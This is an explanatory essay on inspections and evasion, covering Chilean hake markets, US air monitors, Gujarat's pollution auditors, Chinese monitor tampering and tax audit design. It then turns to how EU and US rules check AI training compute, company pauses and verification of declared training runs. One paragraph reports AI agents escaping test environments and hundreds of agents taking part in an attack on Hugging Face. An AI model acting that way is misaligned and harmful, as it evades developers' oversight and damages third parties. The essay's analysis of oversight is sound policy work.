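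Chile bans the catch and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. Vendors sell it from stalls in street markets, and groups of vendors, called circuits, move between markets on set days of the week. In September 2015, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak ran an experiment with the national fisheries service, Sernapesca (*Slippery Fish*, 2022). They assigned 83 of 106 circuits to inspections and left the rest uninspected. Officers searched the stalls, and a vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

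The researchers also varied the schedule at random. Some circuits got one visit a week and others two. In some, officers came on the same timetable every week, while in others the day kept changing. To find out what vendors were selling, the researchers sent 29 mystery shoppers, mostly women in their forties who looked like typical customers. The shoppers asked for hake even when none was on display.

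| Inspections in Chile | Effect on the share of stalls selling hake |
|---|---|
| On a predictable schedule | Down 6 percentage points, not distinguishable from zero |
| On an unpredictable schedule | Down 19 percentage points |
| Twice a week | Down 7 percentage points, not distinguishable from zero |
| Once a week | Down 16 percentage points, borderline |

These effects are in addition to a 36-point fall in the control markets over the same month. The difference between predictable and unpredictable visits is statistically significant (p = 0.036), but the difference between one and two visits is not (p = 0.28). The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that more visits did less good. Neither predictable nor frequent visits appear to have made sales worse than no visits.

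It is easy to see why the predictable schedule failed. If officers always came to the Tuesday market, a vendor could sell hake at the Friday one. Fish that a customer has taken home leaves no trace at the stall, so this case belongs in the top row of the table. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak found that the same vendor sold more hake in markets and on weekdays that inspectors had not visited, and was more likely to close the stall where they had. Sernapesca chose which of a circuit's markets to visit, so this comparison is not random, but the pattern is what one would expect if vendors were avoiding inspections.

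Each visit makes the vendor expect more visits, but it also shows her how officers search, which may help her evade them. She may notice that they rarely open the cooler at the back. Officers were also lenient with "frozen" hake, which vendors claimed had been caught in August, before the ban.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak build a model around these two kinds of learning. Suppose a vendor makes $20 a day from illegal hake, and the fine is $200. She will sell it openly if she thinks the chance of a visit that day is below 10%. If she learns a trick that costs $2 a day and avoids the fine 70% of the time, she will sell as long as she thinks the chance is below 30%. If the trick takes four visits to learn, she will know it after two weeks, halfway through the ban, if inspectors come twice a week, but only as the ban ends if they come once a week.

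The shoppers' records support this account. Vendors visited once a week and those visited twice a week behaved alike at first, but their behaviour diverged later in the month. By the end, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were hiding it or passing it off as frozen. After a fourth visit, almost all of them were. The shoppers saw no hiding or "freezing" in uninspected markets more than ten kilometres from an inspected one. Many vendors told the shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh, and stalls with freezers were no more likely to sell "frozen" fish than stalls without them.

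Because of these tricks, an authority that relied on what its officers could see would also have overestimated the effect of inspections. Where there was no publicity campaign, inspections cut the share of stalls selling fresh hake on display by 18 percentage points. When hidden and "frozen" hake were counted as well, the cut was 13 points and no longer statistically significant.

This does not mean that inspectors should generally come less often, because the ban lasts a month and the vendors were learning throughout it. In the researchers' simulations, frequent visits do worse in the middle of a 30-period run but better again near the end, when all the vendors know the tricks and only the chance of being caught still matters. Their model also reproduces the advantage of fixed dates for a weak authority, which has too few officers to deter sales everywhere but can clear one market by concentrating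 on it.

### Cleaner air every sixth day

Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency uses air monitors to check whether counties meet national limits on particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke and exhaust. Unlike a human inspector, a monitor can't miss something through inattention, but it can be switched off. Many of the monitors collect particles on a filter that staff have to change by hand and send to a laboratory. To save money, the agency lets many sites take a reading only once every six days, and it publishes each year's calendar in advance.

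Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to study pollution on the other five days. The satellite measures how much sunlight is blocked by particles in the air, in squares of ten by ten kilometres, whether or not the monitor on the ground is running. The air near 1,193 sites on the six-day schedule was 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days, which is about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was level across the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the monitored day.

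Nothing in nature runs on a six-day cycle, so innocent explanations are hard to think of, and Zou's checks rule out several. He found no gap around sites that took readings every day. He also found none around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants, most of which followed the six-day calendar but had no legal limit to enforce. At 490 sites that the authorities later shut down, the gap was 2.1% while the monitor operated and disappeared after it shut down.

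After these monitors shut down, pollution rose on their former reading days and stayed about the same on other days. Polluters had evidently been cutting emissions on reading days without raising them on the days in between to compensate, so the readings made the air look cleaner than it normally was.

The average gap is small, but it was largest, at over 7%, after months in which a county's fine particles had exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the level of the annual limit. Counties far below the limit showed no gap. If ground-level pollution moved in proportion to the satellite measure, a county whose air normally contained 15.5 micrograms would record about 14.5 and appear to meet the limit. The effect on a county's long-run average would be smaller, because the gap opened only after such months.

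It is not obvious who could arrange this, since a county's reading depends on many polluters and a single factory gains little by cutting back alone. Zou points to local governments, which face penalties when their county fails and follow air quality from day to day. They can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. In 346 cities and other areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitoring day, though this accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which run at about 60% of capacity and can easily move production by a day. Coal power stations, which often run around the clock, cannot. This is circumstantial evidence, and Zou does not claim to have observed officials coordinating with factories. (Skipping a scheduled reading is another way to keep a dirty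 day off the record.)

More frequent readings seem to have narrowed the gap here. Around sites on a three-day schedule it was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou did find a gap around the three-day sites far from any daily monitor. The agency did not assign the schedules at random, so other differences between the sites may explain part of the contrast. The result still differs from the one in Chile, probably because a vendor can learn from each inspection how to evade the next, while an air monitor takes the same measurement every time and a factory that already knows the dates learns nothing new from repeated readings.

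Zou sees practical difficulties with random dates, the natural remedy. Staff would have to be ready to change filters at short notice. The agency could draw a year's dates by lot in advance, but local governments might learn them and pass them on, which they have a reason to do. He prefers continuous monitoring, which leaves no unwatched days. The agency estimated in 1993 that a daily schedule costs about $41,000 a year per site and a six-day schedule $21,000. Moving the roughly 600 sites on the six-day schedule to a daily one would add about $12 million a year to the $48 million that the whole network costs.

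## Who should choose the targets and pay the inspector?

Zou found that local governments in the United States could prepare for air quality readings because they knew the dates. A firm that hires its own inspector has the easier option of paying for the result it wants. Regulators in many fields let firms hire their own inspectors. Companies, for example, choose and pay the accountants who audit their books. The best evidence on how this arrangement affects inspections, and on whether a different one works better, comes from a field experiment in India.

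### Auditors hired by the plants they audit

Since 1996, plants with a high pollution potential in the state of Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires a private audit firm, which sends a team three times a year to measure pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. The firm sends its report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. A firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certificate if its reports turn out to be false.

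Hardly anyone trusted the audit reports. Plants and auditors told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. The average price was 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At such prices, many auditors could not have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to end the audits, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them.

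In 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator changed the arrangement for a random half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For these plants, they chose the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

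The legal limit for particles in chimney gas is 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At plants that hired their own auditors, 93% of the auditors' readings were within the limit, and most were just under it. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated the readings at some of these plants too, and 59% of their results were over the limit. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose a number just under the limit, because a very low number might attract attention.

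| Readings late in the second year | Plant hired the auditor | Auditor assigned, paid centrally and re-checked |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Auditors' pass rate minus re-check pass rate, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new arrangement removed about four-fifths of the false passes. Among plants that hired their own auditors, the researchers were more likely to re-check those whose auditors also worked under the new arrangement, so the 29-point figure may be somewhat different for other plants.

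Some of the gap could also have arisen without false reporting. Auditors arranged their visits in advance while the colleges came unannounced, so a plant could have run its filters for the auditor and switched them off afterwards. But auditors scheduled visits the same way under both arrangements, so this can't easily explain why the gap nearly closed under one of them. It also doesn't explain why so many readings were just under the limit, since a plant would find it hard to produce such readings on purpose.

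### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement. Among plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, biochemical oxygen demand (the amount of oxygen the waste will use up in a river) averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams, which would still leave the average plant far above the limit. It is therefore unsurprising that the share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

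The reductions seem to have come from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found a reading less than 50% over the limit, but in over 70% of cases where the reading was more than ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even if its auditor reported honestly.

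The estimate depends partly on a few plants in the comparison group with extremely high readings. Capping those readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the readings are genuine, because the same plants had violated the rules before and had high levels of other pollutants. The effect was larger for water pollution than for air pollution, where it was too small to distinguish from zero.

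### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they argue that some would not have worked alone. An auditor with a higher fee and no re-checks could keep the extra money and continue inventing readings. With re-checks alone, auditors would still compete for customers, and a lenient auditor would still get more of them. Assigning auditors at random without a fixed fee could leave them with too little money to take the readings.

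Several audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. A given firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new arrangement than under the old one. The improvement therefore did not come from attracting more honest firms, or simply from making the firms richer.

Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped as well. At plants under the new arrangement, reported pollution declined during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when the bonuses began. Plants that hired their own auditors showed no such jump. But every auditor in the scheme became eligible for the bonuses at once, so attributing the jump to the bonuses requires assuming that nothing else changed for those plants at the same time.

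The evidence on re-checks is more tentative. When the colleges began re-checking plants that hired their own auditors, those auditors had no reason to expect it. Firms that had recently had a plant re-checked then reported more accurately at other such plants, perhaps because they realized it could happen again.

Re-checks could be powerful because each auditor reports on many plants. If the colleges repeat a random 20% of visits, an auditor who invents the readings for ten plants has an 89% chance of at least one re-check (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Only 42 audit firms covered all the plants in the first year, so a small number of re-checks can put every firm at risk of being caught. A tax office that audits 5% of restaurants lacks this advantage, because each owner files only her own declaration.

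Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the colleges might start colluding with the auditors if the scheme ran longer than two years. The regulator was convinced enough to adopt random assignment and re-checks in January 2015, according to 3ie, which helped pay for the study.

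### Monitors that go quiet on bad days

In Gujarat, plants needed an auditor's help to get a false reading. In the United States, state and local governments themselves run the air monitors that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses to judge their compliance. They can leave a high-pollution day out of the record without falsifying anything, because a monitor may typically miss up to 25% of its scheduled days each quarter. The EPA ignores the missing days, in effect assuming that they were like the others.

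In September 2013, officials closed two lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge in New Jersey as an act of political revenge, causing five days of traffic jams. A nearby air monitor in Jersey City had stopped recording three days before the closure and stayed off for 13 days, its longest gap in a decade. A federal investigation attributed the gap to faulty equipment. The timing alone fits either a breakdown or a deliberate shutdown.

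Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for a pattern in such gaps. Local governments issue public alerts when they expect bad air, so the researchers compared how often a monitor produced data within three days of an alert and 11 to 30 days away from one. The Jersey City monitor normally produced data on 88% of days. In the weeks surrounding 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, this share fell by 10 percentage points, and on the alert day and the day before it fell by nearly 29 points. Only 1.4% of 5,000 randomly drawn sets of alert dates gave a difference as large.

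They then repeated the test for 1,359 monitors in 167 counties and flagged 11.7%, or about 159. Chance alone would flag about 68, and roughly half of those would have fewer gaps around alerts, so a flag on a single monitor is weak evidence. The clustering of flags is stronger evidence. Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60% of the flagged monitors, and in the Phoenix area the test flagged 23 of 86 monitors, when chance would produce about four. Flagged monitors were also more common in counties that were violating the air quality limits and so had more to gain from not recording a bad day.

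When Mu and colleagues showed their results to EPA officials, the officials suggested that local agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for the coming pollution. This is possible, but such maintenance should be finished by the time the pollution arrives, and the Jersey City monitor was most often missing data on the day of the alert and the day before. Even if the agencies meant well, the missing days would still make the air look cleaner than it was.

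Jersey City had 37 alert days in the period, so a drop of 29 percentage points removes about 11 readings over several years. That would hardly affect an annual average, but it could matter more for the daily limit on fine particles, which applies to the 98th percentile of a year's readings, or roughly the eighth-dirtiest day. Leaving out readings from one or two of the worst days each year could move a county from just above that limit to just below it.

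The EPA could make skipping days less rewarding by filling the gaps with estimates. Readings from other monitors within 20 miles would cover 38.6% of the missing values for fine particles, and models that draw on satellite data would cover all of them.

### Automatic monitors and the firms that run them

China partly removed officials' control over air pollution readings by automating the monitors. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared the pollution that cities reported just before and just after the switch. Reported levels of PM10, the coarser kind of airborne particle, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Cities switched on different days, so a spell of bad weather can't explain the jump. If the automatic readings were correct, the earlier figures had been about 26% too low (1 − 1/1.35). The researchers found more under-reporting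 in poorer cities and in more polluted ones. Residents also searched online for face masks and air filters more often after the switch, which suggests that the earlier figures had misled them.

Automation didn't end the manipulation, because city governments still looked after the equipment. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes officials spraying water near the sensors. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, took it out when the readings became suspiciously low, and put it back when they rose.

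In 2016, the central government therefore handed nearly all of its roughly 1,500 stations to private firms. It divided the cities into twelve lots and gave six firms two lots each. It split most provinces between two firms so that officials could compare neighbouring cities. The ministry paid the running costs so that cities would have no leverage over the firms. This arrangement resembles the central fund in Gujarat, but the firms also sold environmental monitoring equipment, which city governments could still buy from them.

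After the reform, the chance that a city had given a contract to the firm running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted and so had more to gain from good pollution figures. Once a city had signed such a contract, its stations reported cleaner air, but satellite measurements showed no change. A presentation of *Strategic Capture of Monitors* put the fall in reported fine particles at 6%. Environmental authorities also took fewer actions over air pollution against firms within 15 kilometres of a station.

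Some of the new contracts may have been innocent. A firm that sends staff to a city every week gets to know its officials and equipment, and might win more business there without favours. But this would not explain why the stations' readings then fell while the satellite measurements did not. The satellite figures are much less precise, though, and cities chose when to sign the contracts, so the evidence for collusion is weaker than the evidence from the Gujarat lottery. Fisman and colleagues make a rough estimate that the contracts undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's benefit in the cities concerned.

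One remedy is to forbid monitoring firms from selling anything to the cities they monitor. Fisman and colleagues speculate that the government did not do this because a ban might have deterred firms from bidding to run the stations. The same problem is likely wherever the people best qualified to inspect an industry also earn their living from it. Re-checks by someone else would also be a safeguard, and the firms would not have to give up any customers.

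### Should inspectors choose their own targets?

An inspector who is independent and well paid still has to decide where to go. She can choose sites at random, follow a data-based risk score, or use her own judgment. Judgment lets her act on a complaint or another sign of trouble, but it also lets her avoid inspecting her friends.

J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes a second experiment with Gujarat's regulator, covering 960 plants between 2009 and 2011. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) had the regulator double the rate of inspection at some plants and choose the extra visits at random. The plants that got more visits complied only slightly better. One explanation is that more inspections don't help much. Another is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants, because a lottery is unlikely to pick the few worst polluters.

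To separate these explanations, the researchers built a model of how the regulator chooses plants and fitted it to the experiment. When left to itself, the regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten inspections. In simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This estimate depends on the model, since the experiment didn't randomize whether the regulator could use its judgment.

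Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted most. A regulator with poor information can still have a large advantage over a lottery. Suppose 10 plants in 100 are extreme polluters. A lottery finds one on 10% of visits. A regulator who guesses right 30% of the time is wrong on most visits but still finds three times as many. The rarer serious violations are, the easier it is for a mediocre guess to beat a lottery.

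Tax offices have the same reason to select by risk, and Finland's does so. A formal score is easier to check than an official's judgment, but it doesn't settle every complaint of unfairness, as the court cases in Pakistan showed. A lottery is easier to defend because anyone can watch the draw.

### Why keep some inspections random?

Suppose two districts each have many restaurants, and 20% of the restaurants in each violate the rules. In the first year, inspectors make ten visits to each district and by luck find three violations in the north and one in the south. The next year they divide their 20 visits in proportion to what they found, so 15 go to the north and five to the south. On average they will again find three violations in the north and one in the south, which seems to confirm that the north is worse. They could repeat this for ten years without noticing that the districts have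 the same violation rate.

The mistake is to count violations without dividing by visits. Three violations in 15 visits to the north is the same rate as one in five visits to the south. But if the inspectors had moved all 20 visits to the north, they would have no results from the south, and no later result could correct them. Compliance in the south might even get worse as owners there noticed that nobody came. A risk score built only on past inspections has the same problem. It may predict well for the kinds of firm that inspectors have visited, but it is based on little data about other kinds.

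Random inspections keep supplying evidence about people whom officials don't suspect. The Norwegian tax office built its risk score from random audits, so the score reflected such people too. If an office then chose targets using only the score, it would slowly lose this advantage as people found new ways to cheat. It would need new random audits from time to time to check whether the score still worked.

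Deterrence is another reason to audit some people at random. Otherwise, anyone who is sure that her score is below the cut-off faces no chance of audit. Keeping the scores secret helps, but a patient evader could hide a little more each year until the tax office reacted. A small random chance of audit would mean that nobody is certain to be safe, but it would not do much more, because real penalties are far too small for a 1% chance to make evasion unprofitable. Targeting can deter better than random selection when people know how to avoid being targeted, as when Kasper and Rablen's audits targeted the people who declared the least. A tax office can't copy this exactly, because someone who hides half of a large income may still declare more than her honest neighbours.

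An authority also needs some random selection if it wants to know how much cheating there is. The US Internal Revenue Service runs separate random audits for this purpose. An authority can instead use a single set of audits both to catch evaders and to measure evasion, if everyone has some chance of being selected and the authority knows that chance.

Suppose an office can audit 600 of 10,000 firms. It audits half of the 1,000 firms with the highest risk scores and finds 200 evaders. It also audits 100 of the other 9,000, chosen at random, and finds five. Of the audited firms, 34% are evading, but that rate doesn't apply to the whole population. Each evader found in the first group represents two evaders and each in the second represents 90, so the best estimate is 400 + 450 = 850 evaders, or 8.5% of all firms. More than half of these are in the lower-scoring group.

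The estimate of 450 is very uncertain because it comes from only five discoveries. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from 150 to 1,000. If the office moved another 100 audits from the high-risk group to the low-risk group, it would expect to catch 35 fewer evaders. If it then had ten discoveries in 200 low-risk audits, the range would narrow to about 220 to 810. Whether the narrower range is worth catching 35 fewer evaders depends on what the office would do with the better estimate. If it has never checked the low-risk group, the first hundred random audits are probably much more useful than the second hundred.

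## What do AI developers have to declare about compute, and who checks it?

Since August 2025, a company that trains a very large AI model for the European market has had to tell the European Commission how many arithmetic operations the training took or will take, which outsiders cannot easily observe. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers for false or missing information. AI laws in American states mostly deal with safety procedures.

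### What training compute measures

AI models like those behind chatbots consist of billions of numbers called parameters. During training, computers feed a model text and adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication.

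The European Commission's guidelines for developers (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. One, which works for many language models, is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, this gives about 7.5 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP).

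The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the most operations a chip can do per second, and U is the average share of that maximum the chips achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, 10,000 of these chips would need about 23 days, or 5.6 million chip-hours, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission estimates that a run of that size costs tens of millions of euros.

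*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, gives four reasons for basing rules on training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Developers can estimate the figure before they release or even build a model. Outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, could verify it without seeing trade secrets. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small developers.

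However, training compute is becoming less closely tied to capability. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same compute, and some newer models get much of their ability from computing for longer when they answer a question, which does not count as training. Erben and colleagues still consider training compute the best measure available before release, but they recommend using it only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of capability.

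### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks the model poses, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, still set the threshold at 10²⁵ in July 2026, although it requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. He reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

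*Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that a model will pass it. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start. The notification has to give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explain how the developer reached it. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, but has to supply the evidence. If the Commission discovers an unreported model, it can designate that model on its own initiative.

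Developers of smaller general-purpose models don't have to notify the Commission, but most must keep technical documentation. The required contents, listed at artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the compute used, the training time and the model's energy consumption. The energy figure is not always an independent check on the compute figure, because a developer who doesn't know the energy use may calculate it from the compute. The two figures will then agree even if both are wrong.

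### What counts, and how wrong may an estimate be?

A developer has to count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including later training by the same company and the use of another AI model to generate private training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out compute used for testing the model, for failed experiments and for generating publicly accessible data.

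These rules can decide whether a model exceeds the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to adjust the parameters and 3 × 10²⁴ to generate training data. If the data stay private, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the developer has to notify the Commission. If the data are publicly accessible, the total is 8 × 10²⁴ and the developer doesn't have to. The developer hides nothing in either case, so an inspector would need to know what the chips were doing as well as how long they ran.

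The European Commission also accepts any estimate that the developer, in its best judgement, considers accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips running at 50% utilisation reached exactly 10²⁵ FLOP in 23 days. A developer that assumed 40% utilisation would estimate 8 × 10²⁴. The true figure is 25% higher, which is within the margin, so the developer could pass the threshold with an acceptable estimate and not notify anyone. It must still keep monitoring its compute and notify the Commission if it finds that the model has passed the threshold.

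The margin is reasonable for an estimate made before training, when the developer can't know how well its chips will perform. A narrower margin would be easier to defend once training has ended and the developer has the logs. Under the current margin, finding a 20% discrepancy does not show that anyone was dishonest.

The incentive to misstate compute also differs from the incentive to hide income. A restaurant owner saves some tax on every krone she hides. A developer whose model took 10²⁶ FLOP has the same duties whether it declares 10²⁶ or 5 × 10²⁵, so it gains little by understating the figure. The incentive is strongest just above the threshold, where a small understatement lets the developer avoid the duties altogether. That developer would also send no notification, so the Commission would have no declaration to audit, just as a tax authority has no return to audit from a shop that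 never registered.

### Has the Commission checked a declared figure?

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, has been able to demand information, evaluate models and require changes or a recall. Under *Article 101* in the European Commission's edition, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The offences include giving incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request, but the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

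The Act doesn't set a schedule for evaluations. *Article 92* (European Commission edition) lets the AI Office evaluate a model if it lacks the information to judge compliance or wants to investigate a systemic risk. An evaluation is closer to a tax audit triggered by suspicion than to an annual inspection. Developers who don't follow the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, may receive more requests for information and access to their models.

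*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission can evaluate an AI model. The Commission can ask for the model's source code, its parameters and access to the machines that host it. It can request all the access that the developer's own employees have, and more. It can appoint outside experts, but has to consider whether they had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months. Experts can also come from the Act's scientific panel, whose members are paid under Commission rules, according to the panel's founding regulation. The developer neither chooses the expert nor pays the panel members, which avoids the main weakness of the old audits in Gujarat.

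These powers are better suited to testing what a model can do than to measuring how much compute went into it. An expert with access to the parameters could count them, but would still need to know how many tokens the developer trained the model on. The machines that host a finished model may not be the ones that trained it. The Commission could also ask for training records, but the developer would supply them.

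The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. None of the published accounts mentions a check of a declared amount of compute.

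The Commission followed up on 6 November by questioning the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs.) In one case, more than 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing either. The AI Office was still analysing the answers to its earlier requests.

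Understating a training run's compute has no victim who can speak up, so the press is much less likely to expose it than an attack on another company. Employees could expose it, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistle-blowers.

There is also no official European standard for measuring compute. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. Two developers could therefore both follow the guidelines and still report different figures for identical runs.

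### American laws and the White House accord

The United States nearly adopted a regular compute declaration of its own. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report large computing clusters and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. The cluster reports would have been especially useful to anyone checking the declarations, because they would have listed places where a large undeclared training run could happen.

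New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have had to register since November 2026. It uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations only to help decide which developers it covers. Those developers have to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents to the state. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, far below the European maximum for a large company.

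Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, which would make it the closest American equivalent of a periodic inspection. California's register of AI auditors may help developers find an auditor. In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, leading AI companies agreed to internal controls and an external auditor. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk only its reputation.

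| Scheme | What the developer declares | Is it a quantity? | Who checks | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | The AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | When the AI Office sees a need |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety procedures and incidents | No | The state | No fixed inspection cycle |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety procedures | No | An independent auditor | Every year from 2028 |
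| White House accord | Internal controls | No | An external auditor | No legal schedule |
| Biden order, revoked | Large training runs and clusters | Yes | The Commerce Department | Quarterly reports proposed |

An audit of safety procedures can be thorough without checking the amount of compute a company declares. The auditor may confirm that the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and that a senior manager signs off on each release. She could do both without learning whether the company used 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. If she already has access to the company's records, though, checking the compute figure too might not take much extra work.

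### What could an outsider verify about a pledge or a pause?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down. He proposed, among other things, that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to admitting them whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that Europe had already written much of what Amodei wanted into law.

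An embedded evaluator could see far more than someone in Brussels who reads a notification. But she could check a compute figure only if the company lets her see the records of every training run, including those for projects she hasn't heard of. A company could technically keep its promise by admitting an evaluator who sees only finished models. Outsiders would also need to know who chose her, who pays her and whether she can publish without permission.

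Both companies also announced pauses in 2026. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In September, after another incident with an agent, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident that it had more safeguards.

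A developer that announces a pause is in effect declaring that it will use no compute for some kind of training for a while. This is harder to check than a declared total, because the chips can keep serving customers or training other models, so a data centre's electricity bill might hardly change. OpenAI's August pause covered only "deployment-focused" training, and an outsider would have to rely on the company to say which runs it covered.

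Nothing suggests that either company misreported its pause, and stopping lucrative work loses money, so a company is less likely to do it just to make an impression. But outsiders can't confirm the pauses from what the companies published. Someone could check the August pause afterwards if OpenAI kept complete records of which jobs ran on which chips. The September pause is harder to judge even with good records, because it ends when OpenAI is confident in its own safeguards.

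## How could an inspector check a declared training run?

An inspector could confirm every detail of a declared 10²⁵ FLOP training run and still miss another run on the same chips or in another building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates two tasks. Inspectors have to verify both that developers used their AI chips as declared and that nobody made large undeclared uses of such chips. Undeclared work could take place in a data centre known to inspectors or in a hidden one.

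A developer with something to hide will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors would expose 99% of false declarations but find only 20% of hidden data centres. A developer that could do either would hide a data centre and face a 20% risk of detection, which better checks on declarations would not raise. Baker and colleagues therefore judge an inspection scheme by its weakest part.

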